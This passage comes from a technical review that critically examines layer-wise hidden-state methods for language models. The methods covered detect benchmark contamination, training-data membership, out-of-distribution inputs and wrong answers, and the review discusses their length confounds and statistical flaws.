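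The researchers also applied their detector to the mathematics questions in MMLU, for which they had no labels. It flagged 94.9% of them, and the model's accuracy was 33 percentage points higher on the flagged questions. They interpret this as a sign of familiarity, but a detector that responded to easy questions would give the same result.

### Controlled exposure

To avoid comparing different benchmarks, the researchers tested the same questions before and after training the model on them. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B for 32 passes over the text of a set of problems, and left the detector unchanged. They then repeated the experiment with increasing numbers of trainable weights.

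| Trainable weights | Questions reproduced exactly | Questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| 20 million | 27.2% | 14.9% |
| 80 million | 52.2% | 29.7% |
| 340 million | 69.8% | 39.9% |
| 1.3 billion | 78.5% | 45.1% |

The questions stayed the same, so their genre and date cannot explain the increase. Training changed the digit curves in the direction that the detector associates with contamination.

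But after the heaviest training, the detector labelled at least 33% of the questions as clean even though the model could reproduce them exactly. One reason may be that the model trained on the wording of the problems, whereas the detector looks at the first digit of the answer, and a model can memorise a question without learning its solution.

The first row is harder to explain, because the original model could already reproduce 17.8% of the questions but the detector flagged only 2.2%. In the main test, the detector flagged 95.7% of the Llama questions that passed a similar completion test. The questions in the two experiments must therefore differ in some way that affects the detector's results more than the model's ability to reproduce them does.

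The experiment also needed a control group of similar questions left out of the training, because thirty-two passes over a small set of problems could change how the model begins any mathematical answer. If the detector also flagged many more of the left-out questions after training, the increase would reflect fine-tuning in general rather than exposure to particular items.

### How early the signal appears

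*LogitTrace* describes contaminated questions as showing "earlier commitment". The main evidence is a set of average heat maps that show stronger activity in the early and middle layers for contaminated questions. The researchers also trained detectors on only some of the model's layers and compared their F1 scores, which combine the share of contaminated questions caught with the share of flags that are correct.

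For Qwen-2.5-7B, F1 was 68.7% with the first third of the layers, 81.4% with the first half and 95.2% with all of them. There were two contaminated questions for every clean one, so flagging every question would give an F1 of 80%. The early layers alone therefore did little or no better than that.

If the code works as described, another comparison doesn't show whether the order of the layers matters. It tested a network that averaged each channel across depth, which had an AUROC of 0.504. The program had already standardised each channel across the same layers, so the averages would be zero for every question and the network would have no information to work with.

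Yan and colleagues found that the hidden states of leaked and other questions overlapped in the early layers and diverged most strongly at layers 18 to 20 of 28. Trained probes also worked best at layer 20. The team studied a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had improved on MATH-500 after further training, even though the rewards were faulty (for example, random). They treated questions as leaked if the model's answers changed from wrong to right, assuming that the training had helped it retrieve answers it had already memorised.

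They then tested whether this region affects the answers. A probe at layer 19 flagged 79 of 128 questions whose answers had changed from wrong to right. Reducing the activity of selected neurons for those questions turned 19 correct answers into wrong ones. The probe flagged none of 30 questions from AIME 2025 and none of 100 from LiveMathBench.

This links the internal signal to the model's behaviour, which a classifier's accuracy cannot do. But the labels are still uncertain. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain from such training came from the model adapting to the prompt's format, so an answer could change from wrong to right for that reason alone.

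### Membership inference from internal states

Membership inference is the task of determining whether a text was in a model's training data, even if the model cannot reproduce it. It is harder than detecting memorised text because a model may be trained on a document once and retain very little of it.

*Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (Slonski, 2024) addresses the easier problem of detecting memorised text. Slonski took 100 passages that Pythia-1B had memorised, including speeches, prayers and licences, and matched each by hand with a passage of the same genre that the model had not memorised. A single neuron in layer 10 separated tokens from the two groups with 99% accuracy.

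Slonski then trained probes that reached 99.9%, but their labels came from another neuron in layer 10. The higher figure mostly shows that the probes can reproduce that neuron's labels. Slonski also selected the memorised passages partly because the model was very confident about them, so the neurons could be responding to confidence rather than memorisation.

memTrace, the classifier by Makhija and colleagues described earlier, attempts the harder problem. For Pythia-1B it computes 2,085 features per text, and 431 of them describe how the hidden state changes between neighbouring layers. These include distances and cosine similarities, which makes memTrace closer to the similarity profile than LogitTrace is. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classifies the text.

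The MIMIR benchmark takes 1,000 documents of each type from the Pile's training set and 1,000 from its held-out set. The Pile was split at random, so dates and genre should not differ much between the two groups. On Wikipedia articles, memTrace had an AUROC of 0.89 for Pythia-1B, while none of the nine other methods exceeded 0.52. Features from the middle layers worked best.

However, memTrace worked just as well on a model that was not trained on the Pile. For the original LLaMA-7B, it scored 0.80 on PubMed Central papers and 0.85 on Hacker News posts, and neither source is among that model's published training sources. Some of these texts may have been in LLaMA's general web data, but that should apply equally to both groups. Some other difference between the groups, either in the texts or in how the researchers processed them, must be helping the classifier, and it could be raising the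 Pythia scores too.

Makhija and colleagues also replaced about 15% of the words in each text. For Wikipedia articles and Pythia-1B, the classifier then detected only 14.6% of the altered training texts. The classifier may depend on exact wording, or the replacements may have made the text less natural. Either way, it would miss most lightly reworded copies.

Better test sets exist, but *FiMMIA* (2025) reports that most of the recent benchmarks it checked had severe differences between the training texts and the texts not used in training. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such differences, using OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. They matched the two groups on wording and, where possible, on date and quality. A classifier that only counts words then scored 0.50 on average, which is chance level. Das and colleagues warn that groups which match on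 average can still differ in their unusual examples, so this check cannot rule out every clue to which texts were in the training data.

The best of 18 detection methods reached an average AUROC of only 0.68 on the matched texts. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the groups, some scores changed by up to 0.42. All 18 methods use the model's outputs or fine-tune the model, so the benchmark does not yet include detectors that use hidden states.

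Mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other kinds of text. The benchmark includes 1,040 GSM8K problems that the models trained on and 1,040 that they did not. GSM8K problems have numerical answers, so LogitTrace could run on them with known labels and both groups drawn from GSM8K.

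## Detecting out-of-distribution inputs

An input can be out of distribution for an application without being new to the model. If a bank uses a model to answer questions about accounts, a request for medical advice is out of distribution even if the model was trained on a lot of medical text. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) therefore ask whether a request is within a particular application's scope, and use that application's ordinary inputs as the reference set.

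### TV Score and early stabilisation

Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection*, detected unusual images by their whole path through the layers. They reduced each layer's vector to one number and compared the resulting curve with the average curve for the training images. A year later, *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* introduced TV Score (short for trajectory volatility), a path-based method for language models.

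The researchers developed the method for mathematics because very different problems can have the same short answer. For example, 1 + 3 and the integral of x from 1 to 3 both equal 4. One sample of easy arithmetic answers contained 16,136 tokens but only 14 distinct ones. The final hidden states for such answers are likely to be close together, so comparing them gives little information about the problem. The researchers expected the paths through the layers to those states to differ more.

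The researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 360 problems from MultiArith, a set of 600 primary-school word problems, and kept the other 240 for testing. The model then answered problems from ten other sets. Five sets, including GSM8K, contained simple word problems, and the other five contained harder problems from different subject areas of the MATH dataset. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states of the answer's tokens and measured how far this average had moved from the previous layer's.

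The movements were small for all the sets until about layer 20 of 32. After that, they stayed relatively large for the other sets but died down within a few layers for MultiArith, which the researchers call "early stabilization". They think the model has largely finished reasoning about MultiArith problems by this stage, but cannot finish on the others and switches more or less at random to something that looks like an answer.

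This finding is about change between adjacent layers, but it also bears on layer-to-final similarity, because a state that barely moves in the last few layers must already have been close to its final value. However, the movements are distances, so they would also be smaller if the hidden states for MultiArith had smaller norms.

The fine-tuning could also explain the pattern. It ran for 10,000 steps of eight problems each, so the model saw each training problem about 222 times on average. The model may have settled early on the test problems because they had the same style and answer format as the training problems, whether or not it had finished reasoning. The score also correlated only weakly with whether the answers were correct (rank correlation of about 0.16).

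The researchers counted the other ten sets as out of distribution partly because the original Llama2-7B could hardly solve them. It answered 13 of 395 problems correctly on the set where it did best, and none of the 1,318 from GSM8K. But a model can fail at problems it has seen many times. The researchers also don't report the original model's accuracy on MultiArith, which might have been low too.

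### How TV Score is calculated

TV Score does not use the raw movements. It first measures how unusual the averaged state y(ℓ) is at each layer, compared with the reference problems:

f(ℓ) = (y(ℓ) − μ(ℓ))ᵀ Σ(ℓ)⁻¹ (y(ℓ) − μ(ℓ))

Here μ(ℓ) is the average of the reference problems' states at layer ℓ, and Σ(ℓ) is the covariance matrix of those states, which describes how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. The quantity f is the square of the Mahalanobis distance. With only one coordinate, it is the squared number of standard deviations from the average.

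The score is the average change in f from one layer to the next:

TV = (1/L) Σ |f(ℓ) − f(ℓ−1)|

If f is 4, 4, 5 and 5 at four successive depths, the changes are 0, 1 and 0, and the score is their average, 0.33. If f is 4, 9, 5 and 12, the score is 5.33. But an input with an f of 50 at every depth would score 0, even though it is far from the reference problems.

The formula as written does not work on MultiArith because it requires inverting a covariance matrix. Llama2-7B's hidden states have 4,096 entries, and a covariance matrix estimated from at most 600 such states has no inverse. Saghir (2026) points out in *Useful Features, Backward Scores* that the released code uses a different calculation. For each coordinate, it squares the number of standard deviations from the mean, then takes the norm of the resulting vector.

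The code's method gives extreme coordinates much more weight than adding up the squares does. Suppose all 4,096 coordinates are one standard deviation from average. The sum of squares is then 4,096, and the code's method gives 64. If one coordinate moves to ten standard deviations, the sum rises by about 2%, to 4,195, but the code's figure nearly doubles, to 119. A few large coordinates could therefore determine much of the published score.

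### The theorem behind it

The researchers also offer a theorem to explain why paths should differ more when answers are alike. It assumes that the averaged states at different layers are independent, so knowing the state at layer 19 would not help predict the state at layer 20.

Each hidden state in a transformer depends on the previous one, because each layer adds an update to the state it receives. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) measured this dependence in Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 Wikipedia samples. They recorded each coordinate of the last token's hidden state before every attention and MLP block, and correlated its values at successive points across the samples. The correlations were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth. Dadalto and colleagues describe a similar dependence in image models and treat it as a reason to study the whole path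 through the layers.

Another problem is that the theorem compares how likely two inputs are to have different volatilities. Under its own assumptions these values are continuous, so an exact tie has probability zero whether or not the answers are alike. Even a correct version would show only that paths differ between inputs, not that they are more volatile for unusual ones. The evidence for TV Score therefore comes from the experiments.

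### Detection results

The table gives the average AUROC for distinguishing MultiArith from the other sets. The alternative methods included the probability of the model's answer and the distance between the model's first-layer or last-layer hidden state and those for the reference problems.

| Model | Compared with MultiArith | TV Score | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | MATH | 0.988 | 0.856 |
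| Llama2-7B | Other word problems | 0.926 | 0.603 |
| GPT2-XL | MATH | 0.935 | 0.863 |
| GPT2-XL | Other word problems | 0.949 | 0.832 |

One result was much worse than the averages. To catch 95% of the problems from AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems, the Llama2-7B detector would also have to flag 83% of the MultiArith problems, compared with 14% when catching problems from GSM8K. A smoothed version of TV Score helped in some cases, but on the word problems it reduced Llama2-7B's average AUROC from 0.926 to 0.570, even with the best of five smoothing settings.

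Each comparison was between whole datasets, and the researchers do not report one with inputs of matched length. As with LogitTrace, the detector may have learned which collection a problem came from. When the researchers repeated the test with eight school subjects from MMLU, TV Score did about as well as the distance between first-layer states, although it did better on closely related subjects such as mathematics and statistics.

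TV Score did much worse on software agents that operate phones, computers and web browsers. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, used it to detect instructions and screens unlike those in an agent's training data. TV Score's AUROC was 0.54 on phones and 0.60 on both computers and browsers, while distances measured at the best single layer gave AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.90. They suggest that these agents reason in a fairly uniform way, so their paths differ little.

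Shaheen and Mendelson found more support for using several layers. They converted Gemma 2's hidden states into features with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to describe each state using a few active features out of thousands. They kept the ten most active features at each layer and recorded which pairs of features appeared together at neighbouring layers in the reference texts. A new text counted as unusual if it contained few of these pairs. This gave an average AUROC of 0.92 across 12 comparisons, compared with 0.84 for features from single layers. Following features across three layers did not improve the result further.

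The method performed poorly with the smaller Gemma 2 model on CLINC150, a set of requests covering 150 narrow purposes. Some of the easier comparisons were between newsgroup posts and sentences from film reviews. The sentences are usually much shorter, so length alone could separate many of those texts.

### What happens when lengths match

Saghir tested how much of the apparent success of such scores comes from length. The main experiments used Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, on four tasks: detecting toxic requests to a chatbot (ToxicChat), jailbreak prompts (attempts to get round a model's safety training), hateful tweets and spam text messages. Each task used 200 to 250 normal texts as the reference set.

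One of the scores came from research on false answers. *D2HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured how widely the hidden states of an answer's tokens spread within a layer, and how far the average state of the most important tokens moved between layers. Both tended to be lower for false answers. Saghir applied the idea to input tokens, treating low spread and movement as signs of an unusual text. Saghir also adapted TV Score to inputs, using the pretrained model without fine-tuning, so the results below do not directly test the original method.

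The third score, trajectory radius, combines nine features of the path. Five describe how the hidden state's direction changes between neighbouring layers, two describe how the spread across tokens changes with depth, and two compare the outputs of attention and the MLPs. The radius is the Mahalanobis distance between a text's nine features and their average over the reference texts. None of the features measures similarity to the last layer.

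To match lengths, Saghir sorted the texts into up to ten bins by token count and randomly selected equal numbers of normal and unusual texts from each bin. For example, a bin with 12 spam messages and 40 normal ones would contribute 12 of each. This excluded bins with only one kind of text. Saghir repeated the selection five times and averaged the AUROCs.

The table gives the AUROC before and after matching on the development data. The second column is the average length of the unusual texts divided by that of the normal ones, before matching.

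| Task | Length ratio | Input version of D2HScore | Input version of TV Score | Trajectory radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 2.29 | 0.678 → 0.504 | 0.311 → 0.411 | 0.419 → 0.420 |
| Jailbreak | 3.27 | 0.836 → 0.455 | 0.300 → 0.533 | 0.765 → 0.850 |
| Hateful tweets | 1.00 | 0.551 → 0.514 | 0.395 → 0.415 | 0.379 → 0.395 |
| Spam | 2.34 | 0.919 → 0.530 | 0.528 → 0.805 | 0.828 → 0.848 |

On spam, the input version of D2HScore fell from 0.919 to 0.530, barely better than guessing. It had done well only on the three tasks where the unusual texts were longer.

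A very large first-token state, like GPT-2's, could produce this effect. Suppose the first token's state has length M and all the others are close to zero. In a text of T tokens, the average distance from the mean state is then 2M(T − 1)/T², or 0.18M for 10 tokens and 0.02M for 100. Longer texts would have a much lower spread and would be scored as unusual whatever they were about. Saghir did not test this explanation.

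Matching texts by length can also reveal a signal that differences in length had obscured. On spam, the input version of TV Score rose from 0.528 to 0.805 after matching. But for trajectory radius, matching kept only 118 of the spam task's texts (30%), so the matched results cover only the lengths that spam and normal messages share.

### Useful features with a reversed ranking

Length does not explain why trajectory radius scored below 0.5 on toxic requests and hateful tweets. The nine features it uses did contain information about these texts. Saghir trained a linear classifier on the same features, using labelled examples of both, and tested it on held-out texts of matched length. The classifier's AUROC was 0.644 on the tweets, compared with 0.444 for the radius on the same tweets. On ToxicChat, the figures were 0.656 and 0.457.

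A moderator who checked tweets in order of radius would therefore tend to see the hateful ones slightly later than if the order were random. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC on the tweets to 0.556 but ruin the results on spam, and someone who has only normal texts cannot tell which direction is right.

The original choice of features doesn't seem to be the cause. Saghir chose the nine features from 21 candidates using labelled development data, then repeated the selection four times, leaving out a different task each time. Toxic requests and hateful tweets still scored about 0.43 when left out. Across five models with 360 million to 4 billion parameters, 19 of 20 results stayed on the same side of 0.5, and the other was exactly 0.5.

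The pattern also appeared in new data. Saghir fixed the features and the direction of the score before processing the official test set of Civil Comments, a collection of online comments. The AUROC was 0.467 (95% interval 0.448 to 0.487). An earlier run on the validation set had been inconclusive. A similar test that treated ironic tweets as unusual gave an AUROC of 0.435, while a classifier trained on the same features reached 0.614.

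### How a more distant group can score lower

In all these cases, the average of the unusual texts was further from the reference average than that of the normal test texts was. The ranking still reversed because the unusual texts varied less. A group's mean squared distance from a reference point is

(distance from the group's centre to the reference point)² + variance around the group's centre

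For a single feature with a reference average of 0, normal texts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4 have a mean squared distance from the reference of 0 + 4 = 4. Unusual texts with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 have a mean squared distance of only 1 + 1 = 2. The unusual group's centre is further from the reference, but many normal texts lie further out than the unusual texts do.

If both groups are normally distributed, ranking the inputs by distance gives an AUROC of about 0.41. Ranking them by the feature itself, with higher values treated as more unusual, gives about 0.67. Both rankings use the same number, and the gap between them is similar to the one on hateful tweets.

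Saghir calculated the two parts for each of the nine features. The table shows, in rounded figures, how much the unusual texts' mean squared distance exceeded that of normal texts of similar length, and how much of the difference came from the centre and how much from the spread.

| Held-out texts | Centre | Spread | Total | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | +0.73 | −2.44 | −1.70 | 0.457 |
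| Hateful tweets | +0.38 | −2.07 | −1.69 | 0.444 |
| Civil Comments | +0.18 | −0.53 | −0.35 | 0.467 |
| Ironic tweets | +0.27 | −1.75 | −1.48 | 0.435 |
| Jailbreak | +4.06 | −1.08 | +2.99 | 0.657 |
| Spam | +5.09 | +4.34 | +9.42 | 0.742 |

Saghir tested the effect of spread by moving the unusual texts' feature values away from or towards their own centre until both groups had the same spread. In the one-feature example, this would raise the AUROC from 0.41 to 0.54. On hateful tweets, the AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545, and on ToxicChat from 0.457 to 0.572. On spam, where the unusual texts had been more spread out, it fell from 0.742 to 0.636.

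Spread is only part of the explanation, because AUROC compares individual texts rather than averages. On Civil Comments, equalising the spread made the mean squared distance larger for the unusual texts than for the others, but the AUROC reached only 0.488. The adjustment also requires knowing which texts are unusual, so it cannot fix a detector in actual use.

It is unclear why the unusual texts vary less. One possibility is that hateful tweets cover a narrower range of subjects than ordinary tweets, which can be about anything. Saghir also mentions differences in how the texts were collected and in how the model processes them.

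The original TV Score experiments may contain a similar case. Llama2-7B's last-layer states for GSM8K answers tended to be closer to the MultiArith reference than its states for held-out MultiArith answers were, with an AUROC of 0.354. This could happen if the GSM8K states were more tightly grouped, but the researchers do not report the spread.

A detector based on the similarity profile could have the same problem, because averaging the squared standardised deviations Z across layers also measures distance from a reference average. Unusual texts with tightly clustered profiles could score lower than normal texts.

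### Where trajectory scores hold up

Trajectory radius worked best on jailbreak prompts, with a matched AUROC of 0.850 on development data. The AUROC fell to 0.657 on held-out prompts, with a 95% interval of 0.488 to 0.853, and only 18 prompts of each kind remained after matching. The jailbreak and normal prompts also came from different sources, so the score may partly reflect that difference. Spam scored higher on held-out data, at 0.742 with an interval of 0.664 to 0.796.

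Reversal is not a general rule either, as Saghir found no clear reversal in ten other datasets, using features saved from earlier work. Five had AUROCs clearly above 0.5, including 0.792 for encyclopaedia topics from DBpedia and 0.711 for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text to hijack a model. The other five were inconclusive.

The distance between final-layer states outperformed trajectory radius, which follows the states through the layers, on six datasets of news topics and user requests. On AG News, for example, the AUROC was 0.904 for the final-layer distance and 0.681 for the radius. On toxic requests, however, the final-layer distance did even worse than the radius, with an AUROC of 0.302.

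### Testing a score fairly

For a fair test, the researcher should first describe the reference set and what counts as unusual. They should decide whether a high or a low score means "unusual" before looking at any test labels, and say whether they used other labelled examples to decide.

The next step is to compute the AUROC on all the test texts, then again after matching token lengths, and to report both figures with the number of texts that remain after matching. Ranking the matched texts by length alone helps check the matching. On the Civil Comments test set, this ranking gave an AUROC of 0.501, so the matching had removed nearly all the ranking information in length.

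The score without length matching still matters, because real spam may well be longer than ordinary messages and a spam filter can use that difference. But if the score drops to about 0.5 after matching, counting tokens may work just as well as reading the model's hidden states.

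## Estimating whether an answer is correct

A similarity profile can also describe text that a model generates. The hypothesis is that when the model has high confidence in a word, the hidden state should approach its final value early and steadily. Bu and colleagues use the profiles of every generated token, one per token, to compute a confidence score for the whole answer.

The researchers started from logit-lens plots. In a sentence saying that Puerto Rico was added to the United States, "Rico" was the top prediction within the first few layers, but "was" emerged only near the final layer. They then plotted similarity curves for CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages. The curves fluctuated for longer and converged more slowly for uncertain answers than for confident ones.

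### Scoring each token by its bend

The method first smooths a token's profile and looks for the layer τ where the curve bends most sharply. If S′(ℓ) is the change in similarity from layer ℓ to the next, and S″(ℓ) is the change in S′, the curvature is

κ(ℓ) = |S″(ℓ)| / (1 + S′(ℓ)²)^(3/2)

apart from a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. The search starts at layer 10 because the first layers fluctuate a lot. Bu and colleagues regard the bend as the point where the model stops exploring and starts refining.

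They then compute one number for each side of the bend:

Stability = 1 − variance of S(1), …, S(τ)

Slope = average of S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1) over the layers after τ

The token's score is half the stability plus half the slope. A higher score means more confidence, although the paper calls the quantity "uncertainty".

To score the whole answer, the method adds up the token scores, weighting each by the last token's attention to it. Attention layers contain several heads, which distribute attention differently. The method uses the head in the last layer whose attention is spread most evenly on a sample of the data.

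### Comparison with semantic entropy

Some of the strongest rival methods make the model answer each question several times. Semantic entropy groups these answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the group sizes. If four of five answers mean Paris and one means Lyon, the entropy is 0.50. It would be 0 if all five agreed and 1.61 if they all differed. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) points out that semantic entropy ignores how similar the answers are, both within a group and between groups.

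Bu and colleagues tested six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of four collections. Their method had the highest AUROC in all 24 combinations of model and collection, 0.005 to 0.066 above the best rival. On Natural Questions, which contains real Google searches, it reached 0.837 with Llama 8B, compared with 0.775 for SAR, the best rival there, and 0.751 for semantic entropy. Like semantic entropy, SAR samples several answers, but it gives more weight to the words that matter most to the meaning.

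The method also did better than both on arithmetic and translation. With Llama 8B, its AUROC on GSM8K was 0.714, compared with 0.603 for semantic entropy. The method needs only one answer per question, which cut the running time for Qwen 7B from about 25 hours to one hour on some datasets. These times are for the complete scripts, so part of the saving comes from other processing that the sampling methods do.

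### Late convergence scores higher

The slope does not measure what the explanation requires. When the differences between successive layers are added up, every intermediate similarity cancels, which leaves S(L) − S(τ). The last similarity is always 1, so

Slope = (1 − S(τ)) / (L − τ)

In a 32-layer model, two tokens whose similarity curves both bend at layer 20 can have very different slopes. If one has reached a similarity of 0.9 by that layer and the other only 0.4, their slopes are 0.1/12, or about 0.008, and 0.6/12, or 0.05. The token that converges later therefore scores as more confident, which contradicts the stated rationale.

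Moving a bend with a similarity of 0.4 from layer 20 to layer 28 also raises the slope, from 0.05 to 0.15. The slope doesn't depend on how similarity changes between the bend and the last layer. Bu and colleagues associate uncertainty with hesitant convergence, but a token whose similarity falls back to 0.1 before jumping to 1 has the same slope as one whose similarity rises smoothly.

Stability doesn't correct this, because a token that converges early has to change a lot before the bend. Here are the scores for three invented tokens, all with a bend at layer 20 of 32:

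| Similarity from layer 1 to layer 20 | Stability | Slope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.941 | 0.008 | 0.475 |
| Stays at 0.9 | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.504 |
| Rises evenly from 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.992 | 0.050 | 0.521 |

The token that is still far from its final state at layer 20 gets the highest score. If the method works, it may be because correct answers contain more such tokens, not because they converge early.

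### Two weak parts and a strong whole

Bu and colleagues also tested stability and slope separately, and tried giving every token equal weight. The table shows the AUROCs for their two largest models.

| Model | Questions | Full method | Stability only | Slope only | Equal token weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | CoQA | 0.767 | 0.511 | 0.474 | 0.745 |
| Qwen 7B | NewsQA | 0.743 | 0.448 | 0.504 | 0.721 |
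| Qwen 7B | SQuAD | 0.719 | 0.410 | 0.498 | 0.675 |
| Qwen 7B | Natural Questions | 0.784 | 0.595 | 0.507 | 0.684 |
| Llama 8B | CoQA | 0.732 | 0.525 | 0.526 | 0.705 |
| Llama 8B | NewsQA | 0.700 | 0.493 | 0.501 | 0.624 |
| Llama 8B | SQuAD | 0.730 | 0.597 | 0.505 | 0.669 |
| Llama 8B | Natural Questions | 0.837 | 0.708 | 0.574 | 0.685 |

On CoQA with Qwen 7B, each part alone performs close to chance, but together they reach 0.767. Bu and colleagues conclude that the two parts complement each other.

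Two part scores that are each no better than chance can, in principle, add up to a score that separates correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose two correct answers have part scores of (3, 0) and (0, 3), and two wrong answers both have (1, 1). Each part alone has an AUROC of 0.5, but the sums are 3 for both correct answers and 2 for both wrong ones, so the combined AUROC is 1. This only works because the correct answers are of two opposite types, and the paper doesn't show that real answers divide in this way.

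The SQuAD result for Qwen 7B is especially hard to explain, since both parts have an AUROC below 0.5 but their sum reaches 0.719. If the parts and their sum followed bell curves, an AUROC below 0.5 would mean that a part was lower on average for correct answers. The sum would then also be lower on average, so its AUROC would be below 0.5 too. The real scores may be far from bell-shaped, or the tests of the separate parts may have differed from the test of the sum, for example in how they combined tokens.

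The low correlation with semantic entropy is also odd. Bu and colleagues report correlations between 0.01 and 0.14 and take this as a sign that the two methods capture different things. But two scores that both separate correct answers from wrong ones should correlate to some degree, because both respond to correctness. For Llama 8B on Natural Questions, that alone would give a correlation of about 0.2 in absolute value, given the AUROCs, bell-shaped scores and a third of the answers correct, but the reported figure is 0.064.

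The attention weights also account for much of the advantage. With equal weights, the AUROC on Natural Questions for Llama 8B falls to 0.685, well below that of semantic entropy. The equally weighted version beats the best rival in only 11 of the 24 combinations. The similarity profile therefore contributes less to the published results than one would infer from the headline figures. Nobody seems to have published an independent rerun of the method.

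### Chain-of-Embedding

An earlier method uses adjacent-layer changes instead of similarity to the last layer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation*, average the hidden states of an answer's tokens at each layer. This gives a chain of averages from the embedding h(0) to the last layer h(L). They measure how far the chain travels and how much it turns:

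Length = (1/L) Σ ‖h(ℓ+1) − h(ℓ)‖ / ‖h(L) − h(0)‖

Turning = (1/L) Σ angle(h(ℓ), h(ℓ+1)) / angle(h(0), h(L))

Dividing by the direct distance and the direct angle makes the measures relative. Otherwise, an answer whose first and last states were far apart would automatically have a longer path.

In Qwen2-7B, correct answers took longer paths with smaller turns. Wang and colleagues compare the longer paths to what psychologists describe as slow, deliberate thinking, as opposed to fast, intuitive thinking. They also observe that the intermediate states of wrong answers lie closer to the origin, where a step of a given length produces a larger angle. For example, a sideways step of length 1 turns a state of length 1 by 45 degrees, but a state of length 10 by less than 6. Some of the difference in turning may therefore be due to a difference in the length of the hidden states.

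Wang and colleagues combine the measures into two scores. CoE-R is length minus turning. CoE-C represents each step as a point on a plane, with the step's unscaled length as the distance from the origin and the angle turned as the direction. The score is the distance from the origin to the average of these points.

CoE-C penalises turning only when the turns are uneven, which is less direct than its description suggests. If a chain turned 10 degrees more at every layer, all the points would rotate together and the score would stay the same. In practice, CoE-C behaves much like average step length. With Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B, the length measure alone came within 0.016 of CoE-C's AUROC in all eight comparisons.

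The researchers tested seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and reading comprehension. For each area, the table gives their method's average AUROC across the models and that of the best of ten other methods.

| Area | CoE-R | CoE-C | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.694 | 0.752 | 0.661 |
| Reasoning | 0.632 | 0.635 | 0.552 |
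| Knowledge | 0.637 | 0.639 | 0.561 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.593 |

Neither score needs labelled examples, and both take about a millisecond to compute once the model has answered. But in mathematics with Qwen1.5-7B, CoE-R had an AUROC of 0.384, so it tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones. CoE-C reached 0.772 on the same answers, and length alone reached 0.749. Wang and colleagues attribute CoE-R's failure to its sensitivity to unusually large values, which can let one of its two measures outweigh the other.

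### Reruns on newer models

Later tests were less favourable. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested both scores on several newer models in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its next-token probabilities as it writes the answer.

| Questions | CoE-R | CoE-C | Token entropy | Semantic entropy |
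|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.378 | 0.651 | 0.786 | 0.817 |
| SciQ | 0.323 | 0.696 | 0.775 | 0.790 |
| MedMCQA | 0.509 | 0.565 | 0.624 | 0.670 |
| MGSM | 0.661 | 0.522 | 0.615 | 0.660 |
| MATH | 0.534 | 0.709 | 0.712 | 0.736 |
| MMLU | 0.483 | 0.505 | 0.491 | 0.506 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.513 | 0.540 | 0.606 | 0.625 |

CoE-R tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones on trivia and science questions, and CoE-C did worse than token entropy on every set except MMLU, where no method worked. The results also varied by model. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, for example, CoE-C scored 0.751 on SciQ, slightly better than token entropy.

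Srey and colleagues found that how the two measures related to correctness varied between models. When they gave the same measures to a simple classifier trained on labelled answers, the AUROC was consistently higher. Saghir's results on hateful tweets followed the same pattern.

Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, tested the length and turning measures on three reasoning models, which write long working before they answer. They split the working into 500-token segments and averaged each measure over them. Across science, competition mathematics and route-planning problems, the average AUROC was 0.58 for length and 0.67 for turning, with large differences between models and subjects.

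They had more success when they tracked how the hidden states changed as the model worked through a problem, instead of from layer to layer. Their three measures of this had average AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.74.

### How much is answer length?

Wrong answers are often longer than correct ones, so a score that responds to length can seem to detect errors. The marking method can also make longer answers more likely to count as wrong. ROUGE-L, one of the measures that Bu and colleagues use, compares the words in an answer with those in a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29 because five of its six words are not in the reference. With a typical pass mark of 0.5, the second answer counts as wrong.

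Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, showed that this can distort comparisons between confidence scores. If the marking errors and a score both depend on answer length, the AUROC is systematically too high or too low, and more data does not remove this bias. They compared seven ways of marking answers across four models and four sets of questions. Ranking answers by length alone did well when they marked by shared words or by similarity of text embeddings, but came last when another language model judged the answers.

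Bu and colleagues used both kinds of marking that are vulnerable to answer length, as well as exact match. They say the method does well under all three, but exact match can also mark a correct answer wrong because it contains extra words. Competing methods have the same problem, since Santilli and colleagues list semantic entropy among the methods that length may affect.

Answer length can still predict correctness when a better judge marks the answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and found that length alone gave an average AUROC of 0.67 for a Llama model and 0.69 for a Mistral one. The wrong answers in these tests did tend to be longer. Semantic entropy reached 0.77 and 0.73. EigenScore, which compares the hidden states of several sampled answers, reached 0.75 and 0.69, but its scores correlated with length at 0.83 and 0.89.

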